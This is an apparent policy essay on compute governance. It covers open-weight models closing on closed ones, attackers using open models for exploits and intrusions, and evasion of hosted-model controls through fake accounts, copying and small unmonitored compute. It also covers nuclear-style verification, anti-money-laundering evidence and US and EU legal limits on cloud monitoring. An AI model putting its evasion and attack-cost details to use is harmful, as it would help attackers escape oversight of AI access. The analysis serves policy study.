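Private tests are probably a better guide than public ones, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that resemble the public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. All these figures also compare publicly available models, and AI companies have stronger ones they haven't released.

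It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. By AISI's tests, the gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, however, lists an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

### What it takes to run one

Running a leading open model takes powerful hardware, but not much of it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least eight of them, the number in a standard server. Some models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and would take 20 H200s at one byte per parameter, the precision CAISI used for GLM-5.2.

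Renting 20 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $29,000 a month. That is far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which starts at about 750 chips of a slower kind. Someone willing to wait can do without data-centre chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

Open models are already useful to attackers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000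 each.

AISI's simulations give some reason for caution about such results. In one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 before stalling. The simulated networks also had no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek's models to attack Asian organisations. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI, though the increase may have other causes. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, so using them doesn't prove that a hacker had a private copy. The difference matters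 for control because DeepSeek could close a hacker's account, even though US authorities can't easily pressure it to, while nobody can cut off a hacker with a private copy in this way.

In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. This claim is most plausible for private copies of a model, which leave no account records for a host to hand over.

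### Do open models make hosted controls pointless?

Open models do not yet seem to have made access controls on closed models pointless, because people still try hard to get around them. Hackers steal API keys, and Chinese AI companies have opened thousands of false accounts to reach Claude, although they could download a capable model for free. They would hardly bother if the open models were as good.

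Weak controls on hosted models may also help open models catch up. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models tested above, is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. If Anthropic is right, better controls could keep open models behind for longer, though it isn't clear how much the copying helped.

Training a leading model or serving millions of people still takes thousands of scarce chips, which a provider or a registry could notice. A hacking group with 30 targets, however, might need only one server. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

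Adapting an existing model also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24 operations, which a few hundred chips could perform in 90 days.

Hosted controls therefore mostly give defenders time. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. A lag of four to seven months is useful for software, because developers can release fixes within weeks, though users must still install them. It is much less useful against a new virus, because people's immune systems can't be updated like software.

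A developer's last chance to refuse access comes when it decides whether to publish a model's weights. AISI notes that publication permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove the remaining safeguards. Tornado Cash's developers made a similar choice when they gave up control of its contracts in 2020. Governments have so far put little pressure on AI developers over whether to publish weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

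### What compute scholars doubt

Researchers who favour governing AI through compute acknowledge its limits. Sastry and colleagues say these include better algorithms, evasion, and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They recommend using the compute governments can control to protect against the compute they can't, much as AISI wants defenders to use their head start.

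Others doubt compute thresholds in particular. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that users can improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each problem, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each extra dollar of compute brings smaller gains, so the advantage of the largest models should shrink. The lags in the table don't clearly show this, but they cover only a year or two.

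Developers could also train one model across several sites, using methods discussed in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that reduce how much data the chips must exchange. If many independent owners contribute the chips, there may be no way to shut the training down. The FBI faced this problem when it asked THORChain's operators to block stolen coins. The paper leaves open whether such training can keep up with the largest data centres.

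Barnett ranks these problems by how hard they would be for governments to undo. If someone defeats the monitoring on a set of chips, the damage is reversible. Chips that have spread widely would be difficult to find. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model.

### The nuclear precedent

Several of these researchers look to arms control instead of finance. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* how inspectors check that countries with nuclear power aren't making bombs. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the material, compare it with the declaration and watch the sites. They also look for undeclared sites, mostly by following up tips from national intelligence agencies.

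*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same idea to chips. Investigators add up everything the declared chips could have done and ask the owner to show that permitted work accounts for it, so they don't have to recognise harmful computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the owner can account for 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million could have performed at most about 2 × 10^24 operations at the efficiency assumed earlier. That is a fiftieth of 10^26, too few to hide a leading training run.

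This deals with the problem that harmful and lawful work look alike, which never arose in crypto tracing. It works better for large clusters than small ones. Eight chips running an open model would use only about 17,000 chip-hours, which would fit easily into the 1.6 million that are unexplained.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the nuclear inspection system, but an earlier version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Afterwards, many countries accepted broader inspections, sometimes with access at two hours' notice. The equivalent mistake with chips would be to check Megaspeed's registered data centres carefully and never look for unregistered ones.

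Chips are easier to account for than uranium in that far fewer companies produce them. But enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and Baker knows of nothing similar for AI.

The larger difference is that nuclear inspections need the inspected country's agreement, while stablecoin freezes and chip blacklists can be used without the target government's consent. North Korea accepted inspections in a 1994 deal with the United States, which held for years and probably slowed its programme. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

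## What do such controls cost lawful users, and what does the law allow?

Customer checks affect everyone who uses a service, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong, whereas nuclear inspections affect only a few governments and the sites they declare. Banks have run customer checks for longer than anyone else, so they offer the best evidence of the burdens these checks impose and how much wrongdoing they catch. The US system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep customer records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Later laws also required banks to report suspicious transactions and verify customers' identities.

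### How much criminal money do the rules catch?

By the most widely quoted estimate, authorities seize about 0.2% of laundered money. The figure comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows* (2011), by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The study divided the $3.1 billion that authorities in 38 countries had seized in money-laundering cases, according to US State Department data, by $1.6 trillion, its best estimate of the money laundered worldwide in 2009.

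Both numbers are uncertain. The $1.6 trillion combines earlier estimates made by different methods, and the study's range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion would put the rate between 0.13% and 0.26%. More than 80% of the seizures were in North America, so police elsewhere may have seized very little or kept poor records. But even if the true rate were five times the estimate, it would be only 1%. Police do far better with drugs, seizing more than 40% of the world's cocaine by UNODC's figures.

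Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, compares the amount seized with the cost of the rules. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the paper, *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), quotes the main figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. That is 0.1% of the funds, at a cost of about $100 for each dollar intercepted. Pol's rate is half of UNODC's, though the amounts seized are almost the same, because Pol divides by all the money criminals make and UNODC divides by only the part they launder.

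Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings can't be definitive. The cost figure is at least in line with a LexisNexis survey that put worldwide spending at $274 billion in 2022, though LexisNexis sells compliance tools. Judge and Kashyap (2024) cite the survey in *Anti-Money Laundering* but warn that banks often can't separate this spending from their other compliance work.

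The seizure figure may be too low. Judge and Kashyap also cite criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, who reported seizing $7.7 billion over three years in cases where the main suspect appeared in bank reports. That averages $2.6 billion a year from one agency, almost as much as Pol's total for the whole world. But the same cases produced only $225 million in forfeitures, so counting money seized instead of money permanently taken can raise the result more than thirtyfold.

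Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) estimates that authorities in the European Union froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1%. Even this confiscation rate, the highest of the estimates, left criminals with almost 99% of the money.

Defenders of the rules object that a seizure rate doesn't measure deterrence. If the rules worked perfectly, criminals would give up and there would be nothing to seize. Judge and Kashyap also credit the system with benefits largely unrelated to seizing criminal profits. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, banks used the same staff and software to help block sanctioned Russians' money. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion, using the banks' checks among other tools.

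Pol replies that governments never set measurable targets for reducing crime, so nobody can show that the rules deter it. Each side is right that the other's evidence is weak. Judge and Kashyap think the system is clearly better than nothing, but they conclude that it falls far short of what it could achieve.

The Binance theft is easier to judge because the public ledger shows how much the thieves took. Issuers and others froze 44% of it, 20 times Europol's 2.2%. Much of the difference comes from the stablecoins and from the theft being widely known within hours, whereas banks mostly have to spot money from crimes that nobody has reported to them.

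### Do the reports lead anywhere?

US companies filed 3.6 million suspicious-activity reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996, according to Judge and Kashyap. Including cash reports and other kinds, the total reached 28.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that only about 275 IRS criminal investigations began with one of these reports.

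The estimate looks slightly low even on Anthony's assumptions. The IRS reports that 11.7% of the investigations it opened that year originated from a bank report, which would be about 308 of the 2,631 investigations Anthony assumes. The estimate also covers only one agency, while the FBI and state police use the same reports. Anthony notes that the FBI linked 5,957 arrests to these reports. Most of the 28.7 million reports were cash reports, which banks must file because of the amount, even if they suspect nothing.

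Supporters cite how often investigators use the reports. IRS investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases in 2025, and 88.6% of their new investigations had at least one report on the main suspect. The IRS also says cash reports often serve as evidence in court. But the owner of a cash business will have reports on file whether or not they are a criminal, so the 88.6% doesn't show that the reports helped. The IRS could test this by comparing that figure with the share of similar taxpayers it has never investigated who also have reports on file.

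Anthony thinks these figures show that reports mainly help after police have noticed a crime, when they could get a warrant for the same records. The 11.7% figure fits this view, but the roughly 300 investigations a year from one agency are still a benefit that warrants alone wouldn't provide.

Nobody knows what share of reports turn out to be useless. Police usually don't track whether a report was useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones to stop sending, according to MeriTalk's coverage of an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. In one narrow measure from 2022, FinCEN examined 7,000 reports for links to Russian oligarchs, officials and sanctioned people and found them in 454, or 6.5%. A separate GAO audit in December 2024 found that police never used many of the 167 million cash reports filed over ten years. It concluded that FinCEN could require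 fewer reports, for example by raising the threshold, without making them less useful.

### Who bears the cost?

Anthony cites an estimate that compliance costs $59 billion a year in the US. The government has begun to accept that some of this spending is waste. According to *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, FinCEN claimed $10 billion in savings from deregulation in its review of 2025.

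Smaller banks pay proportionally more for compliance. RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) describes another GAO study, in which identity checks made up 29% of compliance costs at 11 institutions and reporting made up 28%. Small cloud providers would probably face the same problem. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, but a new company renting out a few thousand chips can't, so broad duties could strengthen the largest providers.

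Some lawful customers lose their accounts. A bank risks a fine if it keeps a criminal customer but loses only the customer's business if it drops an innocent one, so it has reason to close any account that looks suspicious. Because banks must keep suspicious-activity reports secret, the customer may never learn why the account was closed. Anthony points out that FinCEN's review doesn't include these customers' losses. Judge and Kashyap describe a "trilemma" among effective rules, civil liberties and access to banking, though they think the current system could improve a good deal before having to sacrifice any of the three.

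The rules have also spread well beyond their original purpose. Judge and Kashyap describe a one-way ratchet in which Congress expanded the rules for the war on drugs and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the 1990s, prosecutors often added money-laundering charges to minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. A compute rule written for a handful of leading AI developers could expand in the same way.

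### A worked example for compute

Most of a cloud provider's flags would be wrong, as they are with the AI companies' misuse classifiers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom misuse its chips, and its check catches 90% of the misusers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. About one flag in 112 would be right. These numbers are assumptions, since no provider has published real ones.

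The provider can improve the ratio in several ways:

| Check | Misusers caught | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1% wrongly flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Everyone, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Everyone, then a second check on those flagged | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Only the 1,000 riskiest customers, 10 of them misusers | 9 | 10 | 48% |

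The third row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. In practice, if one check flags a customer, perhaps for using a VPN, the next often will too. The approach in the last row misses 91 of the 100 misusers, though it seems as good as the one in the third. It also requires the provider to know in advance which customers are riskiest.

A check can still be worth running when 99% of its flags are wrong, if the consequences of a flag are mild. At two hours per flag, reviewing those in the first row would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year, which a large provider could afford. If the provider instead closed every flagged account, it would cut off 111 innocent customers for each misuser. An overworked compliance team is likely to start closing accounts automatically or ignoring the flags.

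### When does a company's search become the government's?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so police often need a warrant. A private company can search its customers' files without violating the amendment, unless it is acting as the government's agent. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a Stanford law student's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, analyzes how this might apply to cloud providers. Much of its argument relies on analogy because the law here is unsettled.

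Appeals courts use different tests for when a company counts as a government agent. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company searched mainly to help the police or for its own reasons. Others ask whether the government compelled the search or worked closely with the company on it. The closest cases involve child sexual abuse images. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. One appeals court therefore held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files. Another accepted Facebook's brief statement that it scanned for a business purpose.

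By this reasoning, Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers would have been safe, because it would have required them to report large training runs they knew about but not to search for any. A law ordering providers to open customers' files would be much riskier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise customers that they won't do this, so they could hardly claim to be doing it for their own reasons. AI companies that host models have a stronger defence, since they already scan requests to enforce their own rules, but a law telling them what to scan for could weaken it.

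The government also can't search further than the company did without a warrant. Two appeals courts have held that investigators need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee looked at, and two others have let them open it without one. In the worked example, a provider in an area with the stricter rule would need staff to look at each customer's files before investigators could do so without a warrant. But the more of this work a company does for the government, the more it looks like the government's agent.

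### Why bank-records law may not fit the cloud

Banks can report so much because of the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu expects the doctrine to cover a cloud provider's business records too, including payments, internet addresses and the amount of compute a customer used.

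The contents of a customer's files differ from bank records because a bank must know the amount and recipient to make a payment, while a cloud provider can bill for chips without reading the customer's data. Courts have also become less willing to extend the third-party doctrine to digital records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for records of where someone's mobile phone has been, even though the phone company holds them. In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled that people kept an expectation of privacy in their email even though the provider's terms let it access their information. The court added that a sweeping enough user agreement might remove that expectation, but doubted that most would.

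Lu concludes that customers who encrypt their data probably keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, much as they would in a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create such protection, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language. Lu's view fits the later Supreme Court cases better, but those cases were about phones, which hold far more of a person's private life than most companies' training data do.

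Terms of service could also affect what the law allows. A federal court in California held that a man had agreed to Microsoft's scan of his files by accepting its terms. Other courts have given such terms little weight. None of the big three providers clearly states in its terms that it will search customers' data for the police, but the providers could change their terms.

Many of the customers who worry US officials are foreigners abroad, who have a weaker constitutional claim. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. The constitutional limits therefore matter most for a rule that also covers American customers.

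Providers may have free-speech objections of their own. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts, such as chip-hours used. Lu thinks a duty to judge whether a model could help hackers would be harder to defend, because it asks for an opinion. Lu also thinks that making a company build a way around its customers' encryption would force it to speak, since code can count as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before the courts resolved it.

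The government also needs a statute authorizing it to act. The cloud rules relied on the same emergency-powers law as the Tornado Cash sanctions. Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that relying on that law could invite legal challenges, and *Van Loon* has since made that risk more concrete.

### European data protection

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and restricts sending it to other countries. It protects people, not companies, so it would cover the names and home addresses of a French firm's directors, and many internet addresses, but mostly not the firm's chip-hours. US law could therefore require an American provider to report data that European law restricts it from sending.

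The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, over concerns about US surveillance. Allison and Triolo think cloud reporting could give privacy campaigners another reason to sue. If a suit succeeded, it could disrupt many businesses outside AI, because thousands of companies rely on these transfers.

### Cheaper designs, and what they give up

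Reporting only total chip-hours raises the fewest legal problems, because providers already have those figures from their billing. But a total doesn't show whether 16,800 chip-hours went to a weather model or a hacking tool. Lu describes this as a trade-off between what is easy to measure and what best indicates danger.

Checking only customers above a threshold spares almost everyone else but misses small jobs. Legislators would also have to keep a compute threshold up to date, because a fixed one would become outdated, as the $10,000 limit for cash reports has. Congress has never raised that limit, as Judge and Kashyap noted in 2024. It was worth more than $80,000 in today's money when the law passed, so banks now report many transactions that Congress originally chose to ignore.

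Confidential computing, which all three big providers offer, protects customers more strongly. It runs their work in a sealed part of the hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the provider's staff can't read it. On its own, this makes monitoring harder, but the same kind of hardware could help regulators. A chip could measure how much computing it did and where, and sign a report containing only that information. Lu argues that this would avoid another fight over encryption.

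The customer and the regulator would then both have to trust the chip maker, and a hardware flaw could let someone fake the reports. Investigators would also lose evidence, because a provider that never held a readable copy could produce only the signed totals if served with a warrant after an attack.

Allison and Triolo suggest a different arrangement to ease other countries' worries about American power. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other, and US cloud companies would only confirm that a report had been made. This would keep French companies' secrets in France, for example, but it would work only as well as each government's enforcement. Allison and Triolo also expect including China to be a major challenge.

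Anthony's preference for warrants suggests another option, in which cloud providers could verify customers, keep the records themselves, and hand them over only when investigators have grounds to ask. Innocent customers' details would stay out of a government database that officials searched 63.9 million times last year. But the government would lose the chance to notice a customer who splits work among several providers. It would also have to learn of the misuse from another source before requesting records, and by then a job that uses a hundred chips for a week would probably be over.
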